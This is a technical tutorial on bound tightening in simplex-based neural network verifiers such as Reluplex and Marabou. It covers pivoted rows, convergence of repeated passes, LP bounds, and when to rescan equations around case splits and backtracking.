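Pivots preserve the solutions of the equations, but they don't preserve the bounds that interval arithmetic derives from them. The small network shows this once both ReLUs are active. The ReLU on p always is, and a case split can make the one on q active by setting q ≥ 0. In that branch f_p = p and f_q = q, and the original equations give:

```
p = x1 + x2     in [0, 2]
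q = x1 − x2     in [0, 1]
y = p + q       in [0, 3]
```

y could reach 3 only if p = 2 and q = 1, but p = 2 requires x2 = 1 and q = 1 requires x2 = 0. The verifier bounds y using only the intervals of p and q, which don't show that both depend on x2.

Pivoting can combine the three equations into one row:

y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1

Now x2 cancels, and the row gives y in [0, 2], the exact range. With its auxiliary variables included, the row is y = 2·x1 + a_p + a_q − e1 − e2 − e3, and in this branch every auxiliary variable is 0. Before the split, a_q could be as large as 1, so the same row gave only y ≤ 3. In this example, pivoting does not tighten the bound until the phase of q is fixed.

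Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, describe symbolic bound tightening, which seeks such cancellations deliberately by substituting each layer's expressions into the next. Simplex chooses its pivots for another purpose, namely to repair the current assignment, and some of the resulting rows are worse than the original equations. In the same branch, the engine might arrive at this tableau (without the auxiliary variables, which are all 0):

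```
x1 = ½y
x2 = p − ½y
q  = y − p
```

With p in [0, 2] and y in [0, 3], the row for x2 gives a lower bound of 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 and an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2. The verifier already has the tighter bounds [0, 1] for x2, so it keeps those, and computing the row's bounds gains nothing. The row's bounds are loose because interval arithmetic treats p and y as independent, although both depend on the inputs.

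For a fair comparison, both sets of equations should start from the same bounds: x1 and x2 in [0, 1], p and q non-negative, and no other bounds on p, q or y. If the verifier solves every equation for each of its variables and continues until nothing changes, it obtains:

| Variable | From the original equations | From the pivoted tableau | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
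| q | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| y | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

The original equations give the tighter bound on q, the tableau gives the tighter bound on y, and a verifier that uses both can obtain all three exact ranges. To obtain them, it must also solve the tableau rows for their non-basic variables. In this tableau, y is non-basic, and y ≤ 2 comes from solving x1 = ½y for y. The Reluplex rules would not produce this bound because they bound only the basic variable of a row.

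Even a good pivoted row loses some information because it no longer contains the eliminated variables. Suppose another deduction shows that p ≤ 0.5. The original equation y = p + q then gives y ≤ 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The row y = 2·x1 does not contain p, so it still gives y ≤ 2 until another equation lowers the upper bound of x1.

The two approaches sometimes give the same bound. In the toy network of Isac and colleagues, x1 lies in [2, 3], x2 lies in [−1, 1], and the first equation is b1 = x1 − x2. With both ReLUs active, the original equations give b1 ≥ 1, then f1 ≥ 1, then b2 = −2·f1 ≤ −2. Simplex can also combine them into the row b2 = −2·x1 + 2·x2, which gives b2 ≤ −4 + 2 = −2 in one step. The bounds match because each input reaches b2 by only one path, so no terms cancel when the equations are combined.

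### How much work each set takes

A collision-avoidance network with 305 original equations roughly illustrates the difference in computation. The following counts are the author's own calculations from the layer sizes, not published measurements.

| Original equations | Number | Weights in each | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Other five hidden layers | 250 | 50 | 12,500 |
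| Output layer | 5 | 50 | 250 |
| All | 305 | | 13,000 |

The query has 610 variables besides the auxiliary ones: 5 inputs, 300 pre-activation variables, 300 post-activation variables and 5 outputs. There are 305 equations, so once all the auxiliary variables fixed at 0 have become non-basic, 305 of the 610 variables are basic and the other 305 are non-basic. A completely dense tableau then has 305 × 305 = 93,025 coefficients, about seven times the number of weights in the original equations.

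One pass takes two multiplications per coefficient, which comes to about 26,000 on the original equations and up to 186,000 on the tableau. If the engine has to form all the tableau rows first, that takes up to four million more multiplications, and a pass over the full tableau could then take about 160 times as many as a pass over the original equations.

The figure of 93,025 is an upper bound, and the actual number depends on the encoding. In Reluplex's basic encoding, no linear equation connects a ReLU's input to its output, so pivots cannot mix the equations of different layers. When the fixed auxiliary variables are non-basic, each layer's part of the tableau has no more coefficients than the layer has weights, and the total is at most 13,000. However, such a tableau can't contain a row like y = 2·x1, because that row combines equations from two layers.

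Marabou's additional equations, f = b + a, connect the layers and allow both the useful cancellations and the growth. Suppose the non-basic variables are the inputs, the 300 variables a and the fixed auxiliary variables. A neuron in the first hidden layer then depends on 5 inputs, one in the second layer on 5 inputs and 50 variables a, and so on up to 255 variables in the sixth layer and 305 for each output. Counting one row for each pre-activation variable and each output gives:

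50 · (5 + 55 + 105 + 155 + 205 + 255) + 5 · 305 = 40,525 coefficients,

or about three times the number of weights.

Fixing phases can shrink these rows again. An active ReLU has a = 0 and an inactive one has f = 0, so with suitable pivots each decided ReLU contributes only a variable fixed at 0. Once all 300 phases are decided, the solver can express each pre-activation variable and each output in terms of the five inputs alone. This takes at most 305 × 5 = 1,525 coefficients, far fewer than the 13,000 weights in the original equations, but simplex does not specifically favor the pivots that produce this form.

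## Why one pass gives weak bounds

Processing an equation again tightens nothing if the bounds of its variables haven't changed. If a pass over all the equations leaves loose bounds, the cause must be how the equations interact. An equation may have been processed before a later one derived a bound it could have used, which another pass corrects. The bounds may also approach their limit in ever smaller steps, so that more passes tighten them but never reach the limit. Or the equations together may determine a variable's value although no single equation can tighten that variable's bounds, in which case more passes don't help.

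### The order of the equations

One pass in layer order carries the input bounds of a collision-avoidance network to its outputs, but the reverse order needs seven passes. Suppose that only the inputs start with finite bounds on both sides, and that the verifier applies the ReLU rules whenever a pre-activation variable's bound changes. If it scans the equations from the output layer back to the first hidden layer, the only equations it can fully use in the first pass are those of the first hidden layer, which it reaches last. The second pass bounds the second hidden layer, again too late for the layers after it, and the seventh pass bounds the outputs.

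Scanning from output to input is better for a bound that the property puts on an output. A scan from input to output carries such a bound back only one layer per pass, so a verifier has to sweep in both directions to propagate both input and output bounds quickly.

Holding back new bounds until the next round can delay propagation as badly as a poor processing order. Sofranac, Gleixner and Pokutta (2020), in *Accelerating Domain Propagation*, measured this delay on 893 standard optimization problems. The average number of rounds rose only from 3.1 to 4.4, although one problem needed 22 times as many rounds.

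Filling in missing bounds is a separate process from improving finite ones. *An Algorithm-Independent Measure of Progress for Linear Constraint Propagation* proves that whether an equation can supply a missing bound does not depend on the values of the finite bounds. So once a pass fills in no missing bound, no later pass over the same linear constraints will fill one in. In the badly ordered scan above, all seven passes fill in missing bounds.

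### Every order has the same limit

The order changes the number of passes but not the final bounds. To see why, we call the set of all variables' current intervals a box, and we call a box saturated if no equation can tighten it.

- Row tightening is monotone, which means that wider intervals never yield a tighter result. Widening an interval can only lower the smallest total L of a row and raise its largest total H.
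- Suppose a saturated box S lies inside the current box. Tightening the current box with some equation gives a result that contains whatever the same equation makes of S. Since S is saturated, that is S itself, so S still lies inside.
- The bounds only ever move inward, so they approach a limit. If the verifier keeps returning to every equation, the limit box is saturated, because an equation that could tighten it would also have tightened the boxes just before it.

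The passes therefore converge to the largest saturated box inside the starting box, whichever order the verifier used. If no such box exists, they end in a contradiction.

In optimization, repeated row tightening is called feasibility-based bounds tightening, and its limit is the greatest fixed point. Belotti, Cafieri and colleagues (2012), in *On feasibility based bounds tightening*, use a general theorem about monotone operators to prove that this limit exists and is unique. The ReLU rules are monotone too, so passes that include them also have a single limit.

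### Bounds that improve without end

Two equations are enough to keep the passes from ever reaching their limit:

```
x1 − 2·x2 = 0
x1 + x2 = 1          x1 and x2 in [0, 1]
```

The only solution is x1 = 2/3 and x2 = 1/3. Processing the equations in the order shown gives:

| Passes | x2 | x1 | Width of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 |
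| 3 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.125 |

Each pass halves the width of x1's interval, so it takes 20 passes to get the width below one millionth. The opposite order takes 21 passes, because x1 + x2 = 1 doesn't tighten any bounds the first time.

A single pivot gives the answer at once. In tableau form, the left-hand sides become auxiliary variables, with e1 = x1 + x2 fixed at 1 and e2 = x1 − 2·x2 fixed at 0. Exchanging e2 and x1 gives:

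```
x1 = 2·x2 + e2
e1 = 3·x2 + e2
```

The row for e1 contains only one unfixed variable, x2. Solving for x2 gives (1 − 0)/3 = 1/3, and the other row then gives x1 = 2/3.

In exact arithmetic, passes over the two original equations never tighten the bounds all the way to the solution's values. The solution starts strictly inside both intervals. An equation can give a variable a bound equal to its value in the solution only if every other variable in that equation already has a bound equal to its own value. Neither variable starts with such a bound, so no derivation can produce the first one. The same argument applies to any system in which some solution lies strictly inside the starting bounds of all unfixed variables and every equation contains at least two unfixed variables. No finite number of passes can then fix another variable. Belotti and colleagues prove a more general version that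 also covers non-linear constraints.

Convergence can be much slower than halving. Their own example uses the equations a·x1 = x2 and x1 = a·x2 with a > 1 and both variables in [0, 1], so the only solution is x1 = x2 = 0. Each pass divides the upper bounds by a². With a = 1.01, the upper bound of x1 takes 695 passes to fall below one millionth, and the number of passes grows without limit as a approaches 1.

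Bound tightening can be slow in the same way on the small network from the earlier sections. One round, consisting of a backward and a forward sweep, was enough to refute y ≥ 2.5. Refuting y ≥ 2 + δ takes about 1/(2δ) rounds, because each round narrows the interval of x2 by only 2δ. That is five rounds for y ≥ 2.1 and about 500 for y ≥ 2.001. Yet the first backward sweep shows that both ReLUs are active, after which the pivoted row y = 2·x1 immediately gives y ≤ 2.

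*The Complexity of Integer Bound Propagation* (Bordeaux, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2014) gives an extreme case with integer variables. The constraints x < y and y < x contradict each other, but if both variables range from 0 to 10⁸, the bounds shrink by only one per iteration, so detecting the contradiction takes 10⁸ iterations.

Bounds can keep tightening forever only if there is a cycle, in which tightening a variable's bound leads, through a chain of equations, to tightening the same variable's bound again. In the two-equation example, x1's bounds tighten x2's through one equation, and x2's bounds tighten x1's through the other. Fully connected networks contain many such cycles because any two neurons in a layer take their inputs from the same variables. A purely forward sweep avoids them because it never uses a neuron's bounds to tighten the bounds of its inputs.

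Most practical optimization problems behave better than these examples. *An Algorithm-Independent Measure of Progress for Linear Constraint Propagation* examined 432 problems in which passes improved some finite bound. In all but 48, progress only slowed as the passes went on, so large late gains after a slow start were rare. But the problems came from a general benchmark collection for optimization with integer variables, not from neural networks.

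### Bounds that never improve

Changing one coefficient in the two-equation example stops the progress altogether:

```
x1 − x2 = 0
x1 + x2 = 1          x1 and x2 in [0, 1]
```

The only solution is now (0.5, 0.5), but no pass tightens either variable's bounds. The equation x1 − x2 = 0 allows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and x1 + x2 = 1 allows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so each equation alone is consistent with both ends of both intervals. Row tightening uses one equation at a time, so it cannot detect that the two equations require different values of x2 when x1 is 0 or 1.

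With e2 now defined as x1 − x2, the same pivot as before gives the rows x1 = x2 + e2 and e1 = 2·x2 + e2. When e1 is 1 and e2 is 0, the second row fixes x2 at 0.5, and the first row then fixes x1 at 0.5.

Stalling doesn't depend on fixed variables. The first layer of the small network has the equations p = x1 + x2 and q = x1 − x2. Suppose a split and the property have confined p to [1, 1.2] and q to [0, 0.2], while the inputs still have their full range [0, 1]. The original equations cannot improve any of these bounds. The rows that two pivots produced in the first section, with the fixed auxiliary variables left out, do much better:

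```
x1 = ½p + ½q     in [0.5, 0.7]
x2 = ½p − ½q     in [0.4, 0.6]
```

Bound tightening can also stall without detecting a contradiction. Suppose x1, x2 and x3 each lie in [0, 1] and must satisfy both x1 + x2 + x3 = 1 and x1 + x2 + x3 = 2. No assignment satisfies both equations, but the first implies only that each variable lies in [−1, 1] and the second that each lies in [0, 2], so neither tightens [0, 1]. If the engine pivots x1 into the basis, one row becomes e2 = e1, where e1 and e2 are the auxiliary variables for the two sums. Since e1 is fixed at 1 and e2 at 2, the engine can detect the contradiction from that row.

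Belotti and colleagues found such failures on random linear problems that they had designed to prevent finite convergence. Repeated passes detected only six of the sixteen problems that had no solution. An UNSAT result from the passes is reliable, but the absence of one is not evidence that a solution exists.

### Computing the limit with one linear program

A linear program can find the limit of repeated passes without running them. Its unknowns are the lower and upper bounds of all the variables, which together form a box. Its constraints require that this box lie inside the starting box and that no equation can tighten it. These constraints are linear because the sign of each coefficient determines which bound it multiplies. Maximizing the box's total width gives the greatest fixed point.

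For the pair that converges by halving, write [l1, u1] and [l2, u2] for the unknown intervals. Saturation requires

```
l1 = 2·l2     u1 = 2·u2          (from x1 − 2·x2 = 0)
l1 = 1 − u2   u1 = 1 − l2        (from x1 + x2 = 1)
```

and the only solution has l1 = u1 = 2/3 and l2 = u2 = 1/3. The linear program returns the point that no finite number of passes can reach. For the pair that stalls, the first line changes to l1 = l2 and u1 = u2. Now every interval [t, 1 − t] with t between 0 and 0.5 is a saturated choice for both variables. The true solution is among them, at t = 0.5, but the passes stop at the widest one, [0, 1], and so does the linear program.

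With continuous variables, computing the limit therefore takes polynomial time, even when the passes never end. Bordeaux and colleagues prove that, for integer variables, even deciding whether a non-empty fixed point exists is NP-complete. Network values are continuous, so the polynomial-time result applies to verifiers.

Whether the linear program is worth solving depends on how slowly the passes converge. Belotti, Cafieri and colleagues, in *Feasibility-based bounds tightening via fixed points*, compared the two methods on the linear constraints of 172 optimization problems. The linear program took 0.05 seconds on average, not counting setup time, and repeated passes took 2.29 seconds. But the passes were faster on 43% of the problems, and a dozen slow runs caused most of the difference in the averages. Nine of those runs were on large problems and needed fewer than five passes. The other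 three took 15, 29 and 321 passes and showed clear signs of never converging. The linear program's final intervals were only about 2% narrower in total.

Belotti (2010) notes in a comment in *FixPointGenCuts.cpp*, part of the source code of the optimization solver Couenne, that the method may help when ordinary passes have stopped at their iteration limit. If they stopped earlier because nothing changed, the bounds have already converged. For a collision-avoidance network, the linear program would have about 26,600 inequalities, two for each variable in each original equation. Solving it would take a lot of computation, and the resulting bounds can still be as loose as [0, 1], as in the stalled example.

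### No pass beats the LP bound

The LP bound is the tightest bound that all the current linear equations and bounds imply together. In the stalled example, the lower and upper LP bounds of x1 are both 0.5. Row tightening can produce a looser bound than the LP bound, as it does there, but never a tighter one.

The proof uses only the soundness of row tightening. Call an assignment feasible if it satisfies all the linear equations and all the starting bounds, whether or not it satisfies the ReLU constraints. Let m be the smallest value of x_i over all feasible assignments, and let s be a feasible assignment with s_i = m. By soundness, s stays within the bounds after any number of derivations, so the lower bound of x_i can never rise above m. By the same argument, the upper bound can never fall below the largest value of x_i over all feasible assignments.

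This argument holds for any linear equations that follow from the original ones, so the ceiling is the same whether the verifier uses the original equations or the rows of one or many tableaux. The ceiling does not apply when no feasible assignment exists, because there is then no s to limit the tightening, and a pass may find a contradiction.

The LP bounds can themselves become tighter, though, because a ReLU rule may remove assignments that satisfy every linear equation but violate f = max(0, b). In the small network, for example, y has no finite LP upper bound until the ReLU rules limit f_p and f_q. A case split can then lower that bound further. So a verifier that alternates between row tightening and ReLU rules can get tighter bounds than the initial linear program gave, but not tighter than the same linear program would give with the latest bounds.

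### The row that gives the LP bound

Passes over a fixed set of equations may never reach a variable's LP bound, but there is always a tableau row that gives it in one derivation. Simplex finds that row when it optimizes the variable.

Suppose simplex has minimized x_i and stopped at an assignment that satisfies all the equations and bounds, and that x_i is basic there, with value v_i and row x_i = Σ c_j · x_j. Simplex stops minimizing only when no non-basic variable can move in the direction that would lower x_i. So, as in simplex's failure test, every x_j with a positive c_j is at its lower bound, and every x_j with a negative c_j is at its upper bound. These are the bounds that deriveLowerBound uses, so the bound it derives equals v_i.

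By the ceiling argument, the derived bound cannot exceed the true minimum, and the true minimum cannot exceed v_i because the assignment is feasible. All three are therefore equal, so the row gives the LP bound. If x_i is non-basic when simplex stops, it is at its existing lower bound, which is already the LP bound. Upper bounds work the same way, with simplex maximizing x_i.

In the example with p in [1, 1.2] and q in [0, 0.2], maximizing x1 ends with the row x1 = ½p + ½q and both p and q at their upper bounds. This gives x1 = 0.7, the same value that row tightening gave above. Maximizing x2 ends in the same tableau, but because x2 = ½p − ½q, p is at its upper bound and q is at its lower bound, which gives x2 = 0.6.

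Reluplex does not normally optimize variables. Katz and colleagues explain that simplex first looks for any assignment within the bounds and then optimizes a cost function, and that checking satisfiability requires only the first phase. A row that appears during the search may be optimal for its variable, but there is no reason to expect this.

Computing every LP bound requires solving two linear programs per variable, one for each end of its interval. This method is called optimization-based bound tightening, and *Three Enhancements for Optimization-Based Bound Tightening* describes it as one of the most effective ways to shrink variable ranges, but also one of the most computationally demanding. A collision-avoidance network has 610 variables besides the auxiliary ones, so one full round could require solving 1,220 linear programs, and the results may be out of date as soon as a ReLU rule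 tightens another bound.

The row that a linear program produces remains a valid combination of the original equations in every branch of the search, so the verifier can store it and use it to tighten bounds again after later splits. If a split lowers the upper bound of p from 1.2 to 1.1, the stored row x1 = ½p + ½q gives x1 ≤ 0.65 without another linear program. This bound is sound, though it may not be the tightest possible. Gleixner and Weltge (2013), in *Learning and Propagating Lagrangian Variable Bounds for Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programming*, apply this idea in the optimization solver SCIP. They solve the linear programs once at the root of the search, keep one inequality from each, and reuse these inequalities throughout the tree with very little computation. In their experiments, this reduced both the number of branches and the solution time.

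### What repetition can recover

Another pass over the same equations finds the tightenings that an earlier pass missed because it processed the equations in an unfavorable order. It also brings slowly converging bounds closer to their limit. It cannot tighten them past that limit, and how tight the limit is depends on the equations.

If the equations form no cycles, the bounds in the limit are the LP bounds. In a saturated box, we can fix one variable at any value in its interval. Each equation containing that variable can then be satisfied by choosing values for its other variables from their intervals, and we can continue outward through the system in the same way. Without cycles, we never assign two values to the same variable, so we end with a feasible assignment. Every value left in each variable's interval is therefore feasible, and no bound can be tightened further. With cycles, we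 can return to a variable with a different value, as happens in the stalled example.

Pivoting replaces the equations and therefore changes the limit, but the LP bounds stay the same. The verifier keeps the bounds it derived earlier, so a tableau with poor rows takes time to process but never loosens a bound. *Impact of domain reduction techniques in polynomial optimization* (2024) mentions a related proposal by Belotti for optimization solvers, which applies tightening to combinations of constraints as well as the original ones. A simplex engine already produces such combinations when it pivots.

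For any given set of bounds, two well-chosen rows per variable would yield all the LP bounds in one pass. Pivoting to repair an assignment produces some of these rows by chance, but finding them deliberately requires solving a linear program for each one. Once a pass changes nothing, repeating it is useless until a pivot produces a new row, or a ReLU rule or case split produces a new bound.

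## When to rescan which equations

The search constantly produces new rows and bounds. Katz and colleagues note that a large network can require millions of pivots, and scanning every equation after each pivot would take far longer than the pivots. An implementer therefore has to decide which equations to scan, which events trigger a scan, and when to stop.

### Choosing the equations

A verifier can scan the pivot row, the whole tableau, all the original equations, or only the original equations that contain a variable whose bounds have changed. For a collision-avoidance network, these choices compare as follows:

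| Equations | Size of one scan | What it can find | Sign of a poor choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot row | At most 611 terms | Bounds from a new combination of equations, but only for the variables in that row | Scans of the whole tableau keep finding many more bounds |
| All tableau rows | Up to 186,050 coefficients (93,025 without the fixed auxiliary variables), plus the work of forming the rows | Cancellations between layers anywhere in the network | Few scans fix a ReLU or close a branch |
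| All original equations | 13,000 weights | The effects of a new bound on earlier and later layers | Most of the equations contain no changed variable |
| Original equations with a changed variable | 5 to 2,500 weights per changed variable | The same bounds as a scan of all original equations | The same equations keep coming back for tiny improvements |

Scanning the pivot row takes little extra work because simplex has already computed it. The other tableau rows need rescanning only if the pivot rewrote them or a bound in them changed. A pivot rewrites exactly the rows that contain the entering variable, the one about to become basic. A revised simplex engine can identify these rows without forming them, because it already computes the entering variable's column to update the values of the basic variables.

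The original equations never change, so before the search the verifier can list which equations each variable appears in. Whenever a variable's bound changes, the verifier adds that variable's equations to a queue to rescan. A pre-activation variable appears in only one weighted sum, but a post-activation variable usually appears in all 50 weighted sums of the next layer, which have 2,500 weights in total, about a fifth of the network's weights.

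A forward sweep often changes all 50 post-activation variables of a layer. If the verifier rescanned the next layer after each change, it would process 125,000 weights instead of 2,500. The queue should therefore hold each equation at most once, and in a forward sweep the verifier should finish each layer before starting the next.

It also helps to record which of a variable's two bounds changed. In row tightening, for example, raising the lower bound of a variable with a positive coefficient affects only the smallest total L, so the verifier can skip the half of the computation that uses the largest total H. The optimization solver Couenne, whose source code is hosted by the open-source project COIN-OR, keeps separate flags for the lower and upper bounds. If the calling code supplies no flags, Couenne marks both bounds of every variable in use as changed.

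Storing L and H for each original equation saves more work, because when a bound changes, the verifier can update the affected total with one multiplication instead of adding up the whole equation again. The equation can tighten a term only if the term's range is wider than −L or H. After a change in the previous layer, usually only the term for b is that wide. If the verifier also stores the widest range among the 50 incoming terms, one comparison with each total can rule them all out. In floating-point arithmetic, repeated updates accumulate rounding error, so the verifier should recompute the totals from time to time.

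### Reluplex's schedule

Reluplex tightened the bounds of the entering variable after every pivot and scanned all the equations in the tableau once every few thousand pivots. Katz and colleagues accepted more overhead from bound tightening than is usual in simplex solvers because a tighter bound can make a split unnecessary.

Spacing out the full scans reduces their average work per pivot. Forming all the rows for a collision-avoidance network can take about four million multiplications, which is 2,000 per pivot if the scans are 2,000 pivots apart. This doesn't count the systems of equations the engine has to solve. Tightening one variable from a dense pivot row takes about 1,200 multiplications, so the two parts of the schedule need comparable amounts of work.

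The published running times give a rough idea of how much time is saved by avoiding a split. Reluplex took about a quarter of a second per split on the hardest property it proved for most of the networks, and about half a second on the two properties with an intruder directly ahead. Suppose a full scan takes ten million multiplications, including those for solving the systems of equations, or ten milliseconds at a billion multiplications per second. Even at a quarter of a second per split, one such scan per split would make up for its own running time if it prevented one split in 25. This estimate does not apply to larger networks. Doubling the width of every hidden layer doubles the number of equations and roughly quadruples the number of weights, so forming all the rows takes about eight times as much work.

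To tune the interval, an implementer can log what each full scan achieves. Scans come too late if one fixes several ReLUs at once, including some that the solver has already split on, and too often if several in a row find nothing. It is better to count fixed phases and closed branches than tightened bounds. Isac and colleagues point out that a simplex run can include many thousands of tightenings, many of which may play no part in the final contradiction.

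### Scanning around a case split

The best time for a thorough scan is just before a split. Any bound the verifier derives at that point holds in both branches, whereas it may have to derive a bound found inside the first branch again in the second. The scan may also fix the phase of the ReLU that the solver was about to split on.

After the split, the equations worth rescanning depend on the branch. In the inactive branch, the range of f shrinks from, for example, [0, 1] to just 0. Every next-layer equation that contains f can now give tighter bounds, so the verifier should rescan the original equations forward from that layer.

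In the active branch, f keeps the range [0, u] it had before the split, where u is the upper bound of b, so the next layer's original equations have no new bounds to propagate. The neuron's own equation does have the new bound b ≥ 0, but in a wide layer this rarely tightens anything. The useful change is that the auxiliary variable a = f − b is now fixed at 0, which can tighten the bounds derived from tableau rows that contain a.

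In the small network, splitting on q shows both cases. In the inactive branch, the original equation y = f_p + f_q immediately lowers the upper bound of y from 3 to 2. In the active branch, rescanning the original equations any number of times leaves the bound at 3, but the pivoted row for y, which contains a_q, lowers it to 2. A verifier that rescans only the original equations after every split would miss this tighter bound.

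### What is known of Marabou's schedule

The published papers on Marabou give no interval comparable to Reluplex's few thousand pivots and say only that the engine uses heuristics to choose when to derive bounds. Isac and colleagues mention that, in every simplex iteration that alters the tableau, their proof-producing version updates its records of how it derived each bound. This suggests that row tightening in that version follows the pivots closely.

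The papers are more specific about analyses of the whole network. According to Wu and colleagues, Marabou 2.0 runs one from the latest bounds whenever the search reaches a new state, and immediately passes any tighter bounds back to the search. The default is DeepPoly, which bounds each neuron from below and above by linear expressions in earlier neurons. Six other analyses are available, including plain interval propagation and several that call an LP solver.

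Marabou has to infer the network's layers from the constraints before it can run any of these analyses. If it cannot, for instance because a user has added constraints that don't form a network, the search can tighten bounds only from individual equations and activation functions.

The choice of LP solver also affects the schedule. Marabou's README recommends building with Gurobi for the best performance, so that Gurobi solves the linear programs instead of Marabou's own simplex engine. The pivots then happen inside Gurobi, so pivot counts from Marabou's engine can no longer be used to trigger scans. Scans triggered by case splits or changed bounds still work because they can use the original equations.

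### When to stop

One pass is enough for some scans. A forward sweep in layer order carries new input bounds through to the outputs, and processing a single tableau row once derives every bound that row implies. Sweeps in both directions may need more than one pass, which an implementer can test by occasionally running a second pass and counting the ReLUs it fixes.

Rescanning a set of equations until saturation gives the tightest bounds that rescanning can derive from them, but the passes may never reach saturation, as with the earlier pair of equations whose intervals halve in each pass. A verifier that runs until saturation therefore needs another limit. If its log contains long runs of passes without a phase change, the verifier is stopping too late.

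The simplest way to limit rescanning is to cap the number of passes. *FBBT_MAX_ITERATIONS*, a documentation page for the commercial optimization solver Octeract, gives a default cap of 5 for the solver's bound-tightening procedure. According to the page, more tightening can take a lot of computation and increases the risk of numerical errors.

The verifier should record when the cap ends a scan, as Couenne does with a flag. Belotti suggests using the linear program that computes the limit only for passes that the cap ended, so the flag shows when that program may help. If the cap ends nearly every scan, either it is too low or the bounds are converging slowly, and the size of the last improvements shows which.

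Requiring a minimum improvement deals with slow convergence directly, but the result depends on how the verifier measures improvement. A second documentation page, Octeract's *FBBT MAX ITERATIONS*, lists a "required volume improvement factor" with a default of 0.999. Presumably the solver continues only if the volume of the box shrinks by at least 0.1%. The volume is the product of all the interval widths, so narrowing one of a network's 610 intervals by 0.1% would be enough. A verifier that used this measure would also have to leave out fixed variables, because one interval of width 0 makes the product 0.

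A purely relative threshold can fail to stop the passes when the bounds converge steadily. In the halving example, each pass reduces the interval's width by 50%, which always exceeds a relative threshold of 1%. An absolute threshold of 0.01 stops the passes after the seventh, which narrows the interval by only 1/128. Since variables in a network can have very different scales, a sensible compromise is to require an improvement of, say, 1% of the interval's width at the start of the search.

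With such a threshold, the small network with y ≥ 2.001 would stop after one round of sweeps instead of about 500. Stopping early does little harm here because the first backward sweep has already fixed both ReLUs as active, and one pivoted row can finish the proof. In other networks, though, the threshold can stop the sweeps just before a larger improvement.

The verifier should store every improved bound, however small, and use the threshold only to decide whether to queue more equations. A small improvement can fix a ReLU, as when the lower bound of b rises from −0.0001 to 0, or close the branch by pushing a lower bound above an upper bound. The verifier should measure each change from the bound it used when it last queued the variable's equations. Otherwise, many small improvements could add up to a large one without triggering a scan.

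### What survives backtracking

When the solver leaves a branch, it has to restore the earlier bounds, because those it derived under the split's assumption are no longer valid. Every equation remains valid, including the tableau rows the solver produced in that branch.

Backtracking takes little work in Marabou 2.0 because its splits only change bounds, so the simplex engine can keep its current tableau. This also works for functions other than ReLU. For y = max(x1, x2), the preprocessor adds a1 = y − x1 and a2 = y − x2, both non-negative. One side of the split sets a1 ≤ 0, so y equals x1, and the other sets a2 ≤ 0, so y equals x2.

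Marabou restores the bounds using context levels, an idea that Wu and colleagues borrowed from the SMT solver CVC4. Each split raises the level by one, and backtracking lowers it. The data structures that hold the bounds and ReLU phases save and restore their contents automatically when the level changes, so the code that derives bounds doesn't need its own undo step.

If the solver stores other values computed from the bounds, it has to restore those too. A stored total L or H that still reflects the tighter bounds of an abandoned branch can yield bounds that exclude actual solutions. If the equations were saturated before the split, they are saturated again once the solver restores the bounds, and the queue should be empty. If a cap had cut the scan short, the solver has to put the unfinished entries back in the queue.

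The tableau rows from the abandoned branch may not have been scanned with the restored bounds, so scanning them after backtracking can tighten those bounds. The equation that closed the branch is a good one to scan first. Suppose the query on the small network is y ≥ 2.5, and the solver splits on q without first doing a backward sweep. In the inactive branch, f_q is 0 and f_p is at most 2, so y = f_p + f_q gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts the query and closes the branch. After backtracking, the solver can solve the same equation for f_q to get f_q ≥ 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, and the ReLU rule then gives q ≥ 0.5. This is tighter than the q ≥ 0 that the active branch would have assumed. The solver could have derived q ≥ 0.5 before the split and avoided splitting on q. If this happens often, the solver is scanning too little before it splits.

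Restoring all the bounds from before a split can also discard later bounds that are still valid. Suppose p ≤ 1.2 depends on split 2 and q ≤ 0.2 depends on split 5. At depth 8, a pivot produces the row x1 = ½p + ½q, and the solver derives x1 ≤ 0.7. This bound doesn't depend on splits 6, 7 or 8, but a solver that records it at the current level will discard it when undoing split 8.

To avoid this, the solver can label each bound with the deepest split it depends on. A derived bound gets the highest label among the bounds used to derive it, which is 5 in this example. If two bounds contradict each other and neither has a label above 5, the solver can undo splits 8, 7 and 6 together, as in the example by Katz and colleagues. The labels take one integer per bound. Without them, the solver can still recover x1 ≤ 0.7 by rescanning the row if that row is still in the tableau.

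Going deeper into the tree needs no such bookkeeping. A split only adds assumptions, so each new branch inherits all the bounds derived so far.

### A schedule to start from

The following schedule combines these choices for a verifier with its own simplex engine. The numbers are starting points for tuning.

```
before the search:
 1   sweep the original equations both ways, at most 20 passes
after every pivot:
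 2   tighten every variable in the pivot row
 3   process the queue, at most 5 passes
whenever a bound changes:
 4   if lower bound > upper bound, close the branch
 5   apply the ReLU rules to the variable
 6   if the change is at least 1% of the starting width,
     or fixes a phase, queue the variable's equations
before a case split:
 7   scan all tableau rows once, then process the queue
 8   if the chosen ReLU now has a fixed phase, cancel the split
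on entering a branch:
 9   raise the level, set the split's bounds, process the queue
10   if the branch is active, scan the tableau rows containing a
on leaving a branch:
11   restore bounds, phases, totals and queue; keep the tableau
12   tighten the row that closed the branch
```

The reasons, line by line:

1. Bounds from before the search hold in every branch, so a higher cap is worthwhile here.
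2. The row is already in memory, and solving it for all its variables takes little more work than solving it for one.
3. Most pivots change no bound and leave the queue empty. The cap limits the work when bounds converge slowly.
4. A contradiction makes all further work in the branch unnecessary.
5. No linear equation carries all the information in a ReLU, and applying the rules takes only a few comparisons.
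6. The threshold keeps tiny improvements from triggering more scans, and the exception keeps the ones that settle a ReLU.
7. Both branches inherit whatever this scan finds. In a network too large for a full scan at every split, the verifier can wait until a few thousand pivots have passed since the last one.
8. A split on a ReLU with a fixed phase would only create an extra branch to close.
9. The split changes the bounds of only two variables, so the queue reaches every original equation it affects without a full scan.
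10. The original equations rarely gain anything from an active split, but fixing a at 0 can tighten these rows.
11. Bounds from the abandoned branch would be unsound elsewhere, while its rows are valid everywhere.
12. With the restored bounds, this row may give a stronger bound than the other side of the split assumes.

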